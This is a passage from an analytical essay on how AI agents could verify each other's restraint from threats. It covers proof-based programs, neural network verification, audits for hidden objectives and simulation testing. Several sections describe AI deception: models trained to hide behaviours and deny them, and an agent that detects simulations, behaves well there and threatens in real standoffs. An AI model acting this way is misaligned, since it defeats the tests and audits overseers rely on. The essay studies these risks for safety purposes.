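The argument may still look like a trick because it does not show where the proof comes from. Let C stand for "both programs Refrain". Logicians can construct a sentence Ψ that means "if this sentence is provable, then C". Suppose Ψ is provable. The system can then prove that if Ψ is provable, then C. By checking the proof of Ψ, it can also prove that Ψ is provable. Together, these results give a proof of C. The programs Refrain when they find a proof of C, which makes C true. So if Ψ is provable, then C. This is what Ψ means, so the reasoning proves Ψ without the supposition. Since a proof of Ψ leads to a proof of C, there is a proof of C for the programs to find.

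Ψ refers to itself, which avoids an endless chain of "A proves that B proves that A proves...". The same reasoning doesn't show that two DUPOCs will threaten each other, because their code does nothing in response to a proof that they will threaten.

Two DUPOCs that Refrain towards each other form a program equilibrium. A player facing DUPOC could get more than 5 only by threatening while DUPOC Refrains, which soundness rules out. Critch considers an objection in which two such programs run on separate computers and announce their choices at the same moment. One of them might seem to gain by threatening at the last second, since its announcement can no longer affect the other. But a program that does this has different code, and no sound system can prove that it Refrains.

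### Unlimited proofs and PrudentBot

FairBot avoids the fragility of exact matching. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they rely on different proof systems.

Barasz and colleagues were less happy that FairBot cooperates with programs that always cooperate, since it could exploit them. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which in the standoff game Refrains only if it can prove that the counterpart Refrains towards PrudentBot and Threatens a program that always Threatens. PrudentBot gets 5 against itself and against FairBot, and 8 against a program that always Refrains.

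The check against a third program is essential because FairBot and the unconditional program both provably Refrain towards PrudentBot. Checking only how the counterpart treats PrudentBot would not distinguish between them.

This check also needs a proof system stronger than Peano Arithmetic. To prove that FairBot Threatens the always-threatening program, one must prove that FairBot's search fails, meaning that Peano Arithmetic contains no proof of the false statement "the always-threatening program Refrains". Peano Arithmetic can disprove that statement, so it could also prove it only if it were inconsistent. Proving that the search fails would therefore prove Peano Arithmetic consistent, and Gödel showed that Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. PrudentBot therefore uses a system that adds the consistency of Peano Arithmetic as an axiom.

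Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot's harshness with a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold who goes out in public could describe the virus as a player that "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by spreading it. The example works because a virus has no interests that anyone wants to protect. In a dispute between two agents, PrudentBot threatens a counterpart it has proved harmless, so it is not restrained, but it gives other agents a reason to make their own restraint conditional.

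Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results mean that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. They single out the perfectly reliable exchange of source code as artificial, and add that the computations might be intractably long.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot may search forever, so no physical computer can run it. Critch solved this problem with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let □ₙP mean "the system can prove P in at most n characters". If the system can prove, for all k at once, that □ₖ p(k) → p(k), then p(k) is true for every k above some threshold, and the system can prove this too. When p(k) is "two copies of DUPOC(k) Refrain towards each other", the condition follows directly from the code, so two DUPOCs Refrain once their limit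 k is high enough.

The theorem works because the proof grows much more slowly than the limit, k. A single general argument of fixed length covers every value of k. Applying it to a particular k mainly adds the characters needed to write k down, and even a trillion takes only 40 binary digits. So the length of the proof grows roughly with the logarithm of k, and k eventually exceeds it. The theorem does not establish how high the limit has to be.

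Critch also proved the result for pairs of different programs. Each program must Refrain whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and each must allow somewhat longer proofs for counterparts with longer code. Any two programs that meet these conditions Refrain towards each other once their limits on proof length are high enough.

Critch and colleagues added two variants. In the first, a program Refrains if it can prove "if I Refrain, my counterpart Refrains". Two such programs both Refrain, even though they resemble two people in a standoff, each saying "I will if you will". Such a program also Refrains when paired with DUPOC. The second variant handles random choices. Each program looks for a proof that its counterpart Refrains with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it Refrains with probability q. Two such programs both Refrain with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.9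 when q is 0.95.

They also argue that the results may extend beyond formal logic, to any agent that can derive beliefs from other beliefs and reason about how it does so. This is plausible for the self-fulfilling part of the argument, but much less so for DUPOC's safety, which comes entirely from soundness. An agent that relied on persuasive reasoning instead of valid proofs might persuade itself to show restraint towards a counterpart that then threatens it.

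### Why the more trusting program does worse

CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection", searches for a proof that its counterpart Threatens it, Threatens if it finds one, and otherwise Refrains. If the proof system is sound, CUPOD never Threatens a counterpart that Refrains towards it, so one might expect two CUPODs to Refrain towards each other at least as reliably as two DUPOCs.

Critch and colleagues proved that two CUPODs threaten each other. Let T be the statement "both CUPODs Threaten". If T is provable within k characters (□ₖT), each program finds a proof that the other will threaten it, and so Threatens. This means □ₖT → T, and by the bounded version of Löb's theorem, T is provable for large k. Each program therefore finds the proof and Threatens, and each gets 2.

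| Pairing | Limit too low for any proof | High limit |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC and DUPOC | Both Threaten: 2, 2 | Both Refrain: 5, 5 |
| CUPOD and CUPOD | Both Refrain: 5, 5 | Both Threaten: 2, 2 |
| DUPOC and CUPOD | DUPOC Threatens, CUPOD Refrains: 8, 1 | DUPOC Threatens, CUPOD Refrains: 8, 1 |

Two CUPODs cooperate only as long as they reason too little to predict each other. Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand one another should consider switching from CUPOD-like to DUPOC-like policies before opening their inner workings to inspection.

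The last row of the table was an open problem until recently. Critch and colleagues conjectured the result for high limits but could not prove it. DUPOC looks like CUPOD with the two actions swapped, which suggests that the two programs must act in opposite ways, but the actions aren't swapped inside the proof checker. Nobody had ruled out that proofs about one action might be slightly shorter than proofs about the other.

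Duclaux and colleagues settled the question for one proof system, which they designed to treat the two actions alike. It adds to Peano Arithmetic a symbol for each action and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a valid proof produces another valid proof of the same length.

Swapping the actions in both programs turns DUPOC into CUPOD and CUPOD into DUPOC, and reverses what each player does. The result is the original match with the players in the other order, so DUPOC and CUPOD must take opposite actions. Soundness rules out the case where DUPOC Refrains and CUPOD Threatens. Therefore, for every limit k, DUPOC Threatens and CUPOD Refrains.

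So CUPOD gets 1 even though it Refrains, because DUPOC has no proof that it will. The outcome is still an open question in a proof system that treats the two actions differently.

### Checking the theory by machine

Duclaux and colleagues formalized all of this in Lean 4, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The work took about two months and produced about 159,000 lines, most of them written by language models. This doesn't weaken the proofs, because Lean accepts only valid steps. A reader who trusts Lean and the logic library the project builds on needs to check only ten definitions.

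About 96,000 of the lines prove that the proof system can verify its own proofs with a limited increase in length. Critch and colleagues had assumed this. The project settles 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs.

The work also overturned an example that Critch and colleagues had labelled easy, a program meant to prevent exploitation. The program looks for a proof of "if I Refrain, my counterpart Threatens", Threatens if it finds one, and otherwise Refrains. Critch and colleagues state that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a high enough limit, it Threatens every counterpart. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. A proof of the statement would make the program Threaten, so "I Refrain" would be false and the whole statement true. Because a proof would make the statement true in this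 way, Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists. Three specialists misjudged a program of a few lines, so developers should not trust their intuition about how agents that verify each other will behave.

Duclaux and most of the same colleagues had already presented a smaller Lean formalization, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026), at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. It covers nine programs and all 45 pairings, including each program with itself. They also built a system of AI agents that turns a plain-language description of a strategy into verified theorems about its results. The system reproved 40 of the 45 outcomes on its own. Such automation would matter if AI agents had to produce proofs about unfamiliar counterparts.

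### When restraint depends on a failed search

The nine pairings that Duclaux and colleagues could not settle share a difficulty. A program could Threaten CUPOD and Refrain towards everyone else by searching for a proof, at most k characters long, that its counterpart's code is identical to CUPOD's. It Threatens if it finds one and Refrains otherwise. Against DUPOC, the search fails because DUPOC's code is different, so the program Refrains.

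DUPOC now has to prove that the program Refrains. The program does so only because its search failed, so DUPOC must show, in at most k characters, that a certain statement has no proof of up to k characters. A proof of this always exists, because one can list every string of up to k characters and show that none of them proves the statement. But that proof is vastly longer than the k characters DUPOC is allowed.

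When a program's search for a proof fails, there isn't always a short proof that it failed. One example is a program that searches for a proof of at most k characters that it Threatens its own copy. It Refrains if it finds one and Threatens otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would Refrain, and the proof would have established something false. A sound system rules this out, so the search fails and the program Threatens. The statement "this program Threatens its own copy" is therefore true but has no proof within k characters. A proof within k characters that the search failed would supply this missing proof, because the program Threatens whenever its search fails.

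Nobody knows whether DUPOC's search will succeed. Duclaux and colleagues show that a short enough proof would let the system prove, in about k characters, that it contains no contradiction of up to about k characters. Logicians know a minimum length for such consistency proofs, but it is well below k. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is still an open question whether about k characters are enough. If they are not, DUPOC Threatens this restrained counterpart and gets 8 while the counterpart gets 1. If DUPOC finds a proof, both get 5.

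The same question affects PrudentBot. Critch and colleagues asked whether a version with limited proofs exists, and Duclaux and colleagues constructed one. But whether two of them Refrain or Threaten depends on whether they can prove in time that a search fails. The original PrudentBot could use a stronger proof system for this, whereas the only option for a program with a fixed limit is a higher limit.

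This suggests that an agent that wants others to verify its restraint should be designed to Refrain either unconditionally or because a search has succeeded. If it Refrains only because a search found nothing, its counterpart may not have enough computing power to prove that it will Refrain.

### What sentence would express threat restraint

DUPOC proves only that this counterpart, given DUPOC's source code, Refrains in this game. Like a successful simulation, the proof doesn't show how the counterpart would treat other agents or act when more is at stake. Proving threat restraint would require a statement that also covers other agents and other standoffs.

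Requiring proof that a program never threatens anyone in any standoff is too strict, because this excludes DUPOC and every other program that answers threats with threats. Only unconditionally restrained programs meet the requirement, and those are the programs that PrudentBot exploits.

A weaker candidate is the sentence "this program never threatens a counterpart that Refrains towards it". CUPOD satisfies this, but DUPOC does not, since it Threatens CUPOD. However, two CUPODs satisfy it and still threaten each other, because neither is threatening a counterpart that Refrains. A better sentence would also require the program to Refrain towards every other program that meets the same standard, which makes the definition refer to itself. Barasz and colleagues list a related open problem, which is how to study agents that reason about all other agents. One example is an agent that cooperates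 only if it can prove that its counterpart cooperates with it and that nobody can exploit the counterpart.

All of these sentences also contain the word "threaten", which needs no definition in the standoff game because one of the two actions is labeled Threaten. The programs never refer to the payoffs, so Duclaux and colleagues could swap the actions without invalidating any proof. A proof in their system shows only which label a program outputs, not whether anyone gets hurt.

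The agents that run the rival computing clusters output messages, network traffic and purchase orders, none of which is labelled as a threat. A formal definition might say that one agent threatens another if, for some demand, it would respond to refusal, but not to compliance, with an action that leaves both worse off than they would otherwise be. This definition has to specify what would otherwise happen, which is disputed. For example, one agent may be sharing demand forecasts that help both firms, and will stop if its rival does not give way. This is a threat only if continued sharing counts as what would otherwise happen. The definition also needs a measure of what each agent values, which may not appear anywhere in the agent's code. And because the effects of an action depend on the outside world, the proof has to rely on a model of that world, which may be wrong.

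If the definition of a threat is too broad, an agent that declines a bad deal or defends itself fails the test. If it is too narrow, an agent can pass while planning harm that the definition leaves out. The proof is equally rigorous in both cases, because it only shows that the agent's program satisfies the definition as written.

### What Rice's theorem rules out and what it allows

Even a perfect definition would not yield a test that works on every program. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what programs do rather than of their code. Under the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do.

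No algorithm can determine, for every agent, whether it will ever make a threat. For any program M, one could build an agent that runs M in every standoff and makes a threat if and only if M finishes. A test that worked on every agent could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

The theorem rules out only tests that give the right answer for every program, which DUPOC doesn't try to do. DUPOC accepts a counterpart only when it has a proof that the counterpart will refrain, and treats all others as dangerous. It therefore rejects some restrained agents but never accepts one that will threaten it. The theorem also doesn't apply to a single game with a time limit, because one can find out what a program without random choices does in that game by running it until the time is up. The only obstacle is then the amount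 of computation this takes.

Developers can also build agents so that the proof is easy, and Rice's theorem does not prevent this. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, did something similar when they formally proved that its code meets its specification. An AI agent could consist of a large planner, which nobody fully understands, and a short final routine through which every action must pass. If the routine lets through only actions on an approved list and replaces anything else with Refrain, a short proof about the routine alone covers the whole agent.

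Agents that behave like DUPOC would reward this kind of design, since they Refrain only towards counterparts whose restraint they can prove. Critch and colleagues imagine that a few DUPOCs could have a powerful effect on a population of agents, but leave open the conditions under which the whole population would come to reward legible cooperation. The design's drawback is that a short list of approved actions also blocks many useful actions. A longer list gives the planner more freedom, but if some combination of approved actions can hurt the rival, the routine will allow it and the proof will still be valid.

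## Inspecting neural network weights and testing behaviour

Most current AI agents plan with a neural network, usually a large language model, and no part of it contains the rule "do not threaten" in a form anyone can read. The network turns its input into a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies these by other numbers (the weights), adds up the results, applies a simple function such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the new list to the next layer. The last layer of a language model gives a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting billions of them a little at a time until the outputs score well.

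The code that performs the multiplications is short and readable, but it is the same for a peaceful agent and a threatening one. Suppose the two firms with rival computing clusters start from the same language model, and one trains its copy to make threats when electricity is scarce. A counterpart comparing the two weight files would find many numbers that differ slightly, but nothing to show which file belongs to the dangerous agent.

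Exact matching is as fragile for network weights as it is for source code. If a developer swaps two neurons within a layer, along with their connections, the file changes but the network computes the same outputs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a "representational bottleneck" between neural network agents: feeding one network's weights into another takes too much computation, and it is unclear how the receiving network should interpret them. In the paper, agents write their policies as source code instead.

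Weights are still useful because a counterpart that holds them can run the network as often as it likes from the same starting point, read the intermediate numbers (the activations), and change them to see what happens. As with any program, each run shows only what happens on one input. Claims about many inputs are harder to verify, because a message of 1,000 word fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different forms.

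### Formal verification

Researchers in formal verification try to prove such claims anyway. A verifier takes the network's weights, a precise description of a set X of permitted inputs, and a condition ψ on the output. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the task as showing that

for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds,

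where f is the function that the network computes. The verifier either proves this, finds an input that breaks the condition, or gives up. For a cluster agent, X might be every message a rival could send about a block of electricity, and ψ might be "the reply is not a threat".

Most tools track ranges of values. For example, a network might have two inputs, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes their sum and their difference, which both lie between −2 and 2. The second layer adds these two results, which gives twice the first input, so the true output also lies between −2 and 2. A tool that tracks only ranges does not account for the sum and the difference depending on the same inputs, so it adds their ranges and gets −4 to 4. That answer is sound because it contains every true output, but if the safety limit is 3, the tool cannot certify the network even though it is safe. The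 excess grows from layer to layer in deep networks.

Better tools keep formulas in terms of the original inputs, which gives the exact range in this example. When their bounds are still too loose, they split the input set into pieces and check each piece separately. This eventually settles every case, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially. The problem is NP-complete for networks that replace negative values with zero, so nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. Memory often runs out first. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone, before the verifier stores any of its own calculations. They cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on their wide test networks, without changing the bounds, by splitting the weights between two graphics processors.

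*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition that shows what these tools can currently do. The table lists some of the tasks. Parameters are the weights plus a few similar numbers.

| What the network does | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate stays in an expected range for given ranges of sensor readings |
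| Predicts settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Any breach of the grid's limits stays within a tolerance |
| Classifies small images with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays correct when each pixel value shifts by up to 1/255 |
| Classifies photographs | 138 million | The label stays correct when selected pixels change |

The third row is the most relevant because language models are also transformers. Its proposers kept the networks shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, and the resulting models label only about 60 per cent of unaltered images correctly. A language model with 70 billion parameters is roughly 900,000 times as large as one of these networks. The competition's sentence classifiers have about 4,000 parameters. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) still calls the opacity of language models a fundamental challenge for certification,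 and draws on formal language theory for another approach.

The other gap is in the specifications, and larger computers would not fix it. All the properties in the table are statements about numerical ranges and labels. As with source code, nobody has a formula for "the reply is not a threat", and the set of messages that might provoke a threat is much harder to describe than the set of small changes to a photograph. A claim about how two agents treat each other also involves two networks, and the competition's standard language could not express properties of several networks until its 2026 revision.

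Even a finished proof may describe a slightly idealised network, because hardware rounds numbers but verification algorithms often assume exact arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues warn that when an input is very close to the boundary of a property, numerical details of how the network runs can determine whether it counts as a violation.

### Proofs built from an understanding of the network

A verifier that understands how a network works can use shorter proofs to check its performance. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights, the algorithm it learned in training. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used it to shorten such proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to take four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The models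 were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

The algorithm was simple. A transformer gives different amounts of attention to different parts of its input, and these models gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one. They then copied whatever they were attending to, so they usually output the largest number.

The crudest proof runs a model on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Knowing that the order of the four numbers hardly matters, Gross and colleagues could check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers and assume the worst about the rest. This proof guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 per cent and takes about four million times fewer operations. A still shorter proof, which takes about 2²¹ operations, guarantees only 70.2 per cent.

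The guarantee weakens because no explanation covers everything in the weights. The unexplained parts look like noise and may be harmless in practice, but a proof has to cover the worst case, in which they combine to do the most damage. One of the shorter proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003 per cent for models that are almost always right. Gross and colleagues identify this compounding of unexplained errors as a key challenge for the method. It gets worse with every component added, and a large language model has vastly more components than their one-layer models.

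The guarantee also covers only average accuracy. An accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent allows failures on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and a counterpart worried about one rare standoff needs to know which inputs those are. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) names two later papers that use the method and presents it mainly as a way to grade explanations of networks, which is useful but far from certifying an agent. The method can grade explanations because a more faithful one yields a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof.

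### Auditing for hidden behaviour

Auditors look for evidence rather than proof, which lets them work on much larger models. Marks and colleagues (2025) introduced several auditing techniques in work on models with hidden objectives. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) then tested such techniques on many models in *AuditBench*. Their auditor was an AI agent, which makes the study unusually close to the case of one agent inspecting another.

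Researchers trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. In each copy, they planted the behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then used one of two further kinds of training to stop the model from admitting it. An AI auditor built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

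The auditor succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using only ordinary conversation. This rose to 58.0 per cent with the best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied prompts for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered activations, which requires access to the weights, did worse than the best tools that needed only conversation. The activation tools helped on some of the models trained on documents but made almost no difference on those trained on conversations. One of them, which pushed activations towards honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

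Weights may still be useful to an auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could uncover relevant evidence but still not help, because the agent used them too little, could not tell relevant evidence from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A more capable auditor might get further with the same tools.

A counterpart most needs to know the miss rate, which is the probability that inspection passes an agent that will threaten. If a hidden policy of threatening were as hard to find as these behaviours, the best tool would miss it 42 per cent of the time. If the counterpart initially thought an agent was as likely to be restrained as not, a clean audit would raise the probability of restraint to about 70 per cent. This assumes that the audit never flags a restrained agent. The experiment did not measure how often that happens, because all 56 models had a behaviour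 to find and the auditor always submitted ten guesses.

Repeating the audit helps less than it would if failures were independent, in which case ten audits would cut the miss rate to about 0.02 per cent. Failures depend heavily on how the behaviour got into the model. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of audits on the models trained on documents and far less often on the others, so a behaviour missed in one audit is likely to be missed in the next. Flattery also shows up in everyday conversation, whereas a policy that applies only in a serious standoff may not. Theoretical work shows that some planted behaviours can be infeasible to detect.

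### What a clean record of tests proves

The remaining method is to put a copy of the agent into many simulated standoffs and count the threats it makes. This works on models of any size, even if the counterpart never sees their weights, and the strength of the evidence is simple to calculate.

Suppose the agent threatens with probability p in each trial, independently. The chance of seeing no threats in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

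(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a tester sees no threats in 3,000 trials, the upper bound on the threat rate is about 0.1 per cent. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a threat.

Testing in simulated disputes gives stronger evidence of restraint than a track record. A hundred small disputes without a threat barely distinguish a restrained agent from an opportunist that makes a threat in one small dispute out of a thousand. In 3,000 simulated disputes, this opportunist would have a 95 per cent chance of making at least one threat. If the two kinds of agent were equally likely at the start, an agent that made no threats in the simulations would be about 95 per cent likely to be restrained.

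But the bound applies only to situations like those tested, in the proportions in which the tester sampled them. Imagine an agent that threatens only when a dispute could put its owner out of business, and always does so then. If one simulated dispute in 10,000 is of that kind, there is a 74 per cent chance that 3,000 trials will include none, in which case the agent passes. The bound of 0.1 per cent is still correct, because the agent's overall threat rate is 0.01 per cent, even though it threatens every time in these high-stakes disputes.

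A tester could run all 3,000 trials on the dangerous situation if it knew what that situation looked like. Often it won't know, because a serious standoff between powerful agents may have no precedent, and the trigger could be anything from the size of the stakes to the identity of the rival.

Trials are also rarely independent. Anthropic has a set of tests designed to tempt its models into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for financial crimes. Blackmail is a threat, so these tests come closer to measuring threat restraint than most evaluations do. However, according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the set consists of many similar variants of three core scenarios. Thousands of runs can show how a model behaves in those three scenarios, but as a sample of extreme situations in general, they are closer to three trials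 than to thousands. Three trials without a threat would only rule out threat rates above 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

### When the agent recognises the test

Anthropic decided not to publish full results from those scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model wrote in many transcripts that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic therefore did not trust its behaviour there to show what it would do in a real emergency.

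Researchers can now measure how well language models recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 language models which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had reported scores of up to 0.83, and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

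These numbers are sensitive to the method. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen to suit one model could perform near chance on another. They also found that, among transcripts of real use, models tended to rate those from Anthropic's Claude models as less test-like than those from GPT or Gemini models. More importantly, they measured what a model can detect when asked directly, which they treat as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, but this limit holds only if the model answers honestly.

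Discrimination this accurate would be enough to defeat a check by simulation. Suppose a counterpart runs the ε-grounded program, which usually simulates the other agent and copies its move, with ε at 0.1. A dishonest agent recognises 80 per cent of simulations and mistakes 20 per cent of real standoffs for simulations, which corresponds to an AUROC in the 0.80s. It refrains when it believes it is in a simulation and threatens otherwise. It therefore threatens in 80 per cent of real standoffs, while the counterpart threatens in only 18 per cent. The dishonest agent earns about 6.4 on average, compared with 5 for honest restraint.

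The danger could be smaller than this suggests. Li and colleagues' real transcripts come from everyday chats and coding sessions, which look unlike an evaluation. A real standoff between powerful agents would be so unusual that it might also look like a test. If it did, an agent that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would behave well in the standoff too. Nobody has measured how well models distinguish real emergencies from invented ones, because there are few real ones to use.

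Reading what a model writes can't rule out that it has recognised a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a developer's count of explicit remarks about testing, and warns that their absence is no evidence that the model is unaware. A model's activations reveal more. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes simple classifiers that use these activations to distinguish tests from real use. The classifiers work considerably better once the model has had supervised training on example responses.

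Anthropic used this method to look for unspoken recognition of tests in its model Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests showed signs that the model privately considered that it might be in a test. The activations pointed to recognition in 6.8 per cent of individual turns, and the written output in 1.1 per cent. So a counterpart with access to activations would have caught about six times as many cases as one that could only read the written output. A further 9.4 per cent of turns were unclear.

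The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Research collected in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) shows that models often behave more safely when they mention being in a test. In one study, adding such remarks to a model's reasoning or removing them changed how often it acted covertly. In another study, on open models, similar edits had little or no effect on the answers.

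A counterpart with the weights could also suppress the agent's internal signal that it recognises a test, then run the test again. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which such interventions changed safety-relevant behaviour. If the agent refrains in ordinary tests but makes threats once the signal is suppressed, the counterpart has learned something it could not have learned from conversation. If the agent still refrains, the evidence of restraint is stronger, although the suppression may have been incomplete.

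Developers are better placed than a rival's agent to inspect and test their own models, since they hold the weights and training data and can test for months, but they still revise their conclusions. In its 2026 documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

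### Language models as readers of code

AI agents are much better able to inspect each other's source code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models read and write code in program games.

For the reading test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner took 239 programs from a public library of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs average 76 lines, and 85 of them make random choices. A model had to predict, from the code alone, whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to get the right answers. To check that the models were following the logic rather than recognising a famous strategy by its name, they repeated the test with the comments removed and the class names masked, and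 again with nearly all names scrambled.

| Model | Original code | Class names masked | Names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner got the figures for DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and Qwen with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, which helped every model they tried it on. It raised Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent. Scrambling the names in the code lowered the stronger models' accuracy by only a few points, so their predictions relied mostly on the code's logic. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

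Although 88 per cent accuracy is impressive for reading code, it is poor for a safeguard. If two restrained agents each read the other's code with that accuracy, and their errors were independent, both would reach the right verdict only 77 per cent of the time. The task was also easy. If a program makes no random choices, a counterpart can get the exact answer by running it for ten rounds. Reading the code becomes valuable for questions that a few runs can't settle, such as how a program treats every possible opponent, and the test did not include those. However, the models tested were those available in 2025, and newer ones probably read code better.

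In the second part of the study, copies of the language model Kimi K2 played against each other in matches of ten stages. At each stage, an agent could see its opponent's previous program and the results so far. It wrote a plan in plain language, then turned the plan into a Python program that played ten rounds. The two base games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses two points when the other takes a coin of their colour.

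Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the agents one of three objectives. Some had to maximise their score. Others had to do so as cooperatively as possible, defending themselves if necessary. The third group could mislead opponents, including through the logic or presentation of their code. Another language model, GPT-4o, then classified the strategies. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against what they had seen, and the deceptive ones tried exploitation most often. Feints, programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead, were rare except among the deceptive agents.

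The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only moderately to the other two kinds. All three kinds scored best against cooperative opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated an evolving population in which successful types become more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations could settle on cooperative agents or on deceptive ones, depending on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, the pure score-maximisers took over the whole population.

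The programs read their opponents' code mostly at the first stage. After that, the agents relied on the history of play and adjusted their own programs between stages. Agents that meet repeatedly may therefore find a track record more convenient than inspection, but agents in a one-time standoff would have only the code to rely on.

The neural networks in this study read Python code, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner explicitly contrast with opaque neural weights. The study supports the idea that agents can check each other's restraint when it is written in code, but it doesn't test whether they can do so by inspecting weights.

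### Readable rules around an opaque model

In these games, the language model writes a Python program, and only that program runs during the stage's ten rounds. A counterpart that understands the program therefore has nothing else to check. Lin and colleagues similarly have a language model repeatedly rewrite a policy in response to the opponent's code. Delegating to a program removes the need to inspect the model's weights, but the agent can't use the model's judgement during the dispute.

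Most agents will need that judgement, so a more practical design lets the model make decisions but passes its actions through a short routine whose behaviour can be proved. For example, a cluster agent's routine might allow it to propose a division of the electricity, accept one, or decline and wait for the next auction, while blocking all traffic to the rival's network. The rival could then confirm that this agent will not jam its network, whatever the weights contain.

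If the owner also wants the agent to send messages in ordinary language, the model could write a threat. To block threats, the routine needs a filter that can tell them from warnings and refusals to trade, and the practical way to build one is with another neural network. The filter does only one job and can be much smaller than the planner, which makes it easier to test. But it is still a set of weights, and it is far larger than the sentence classifiers that verification tools can handle.

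The filter matters less than it first appears, because a counterpart that has read the routine can dismiss as a bluff any threat the routine makes impossible to carry out. The counterpart mainly needs to check the list of harmful actions, which is a shorter and more concrete task than checking everything the model might write.

Conditional restraint complicates this design, because an agent that refrains only towards restrained counterparts has to decide which ones are restrained. If its routine leaves that decision to the model, its behaviour depends on the weights again, and the rival cannot predict from the code whether it will be judged restrained. If the routine checks only the counterpart's routine, as a DUPOC would, both agents can prove what they need about a few pages of code without analysing either model.

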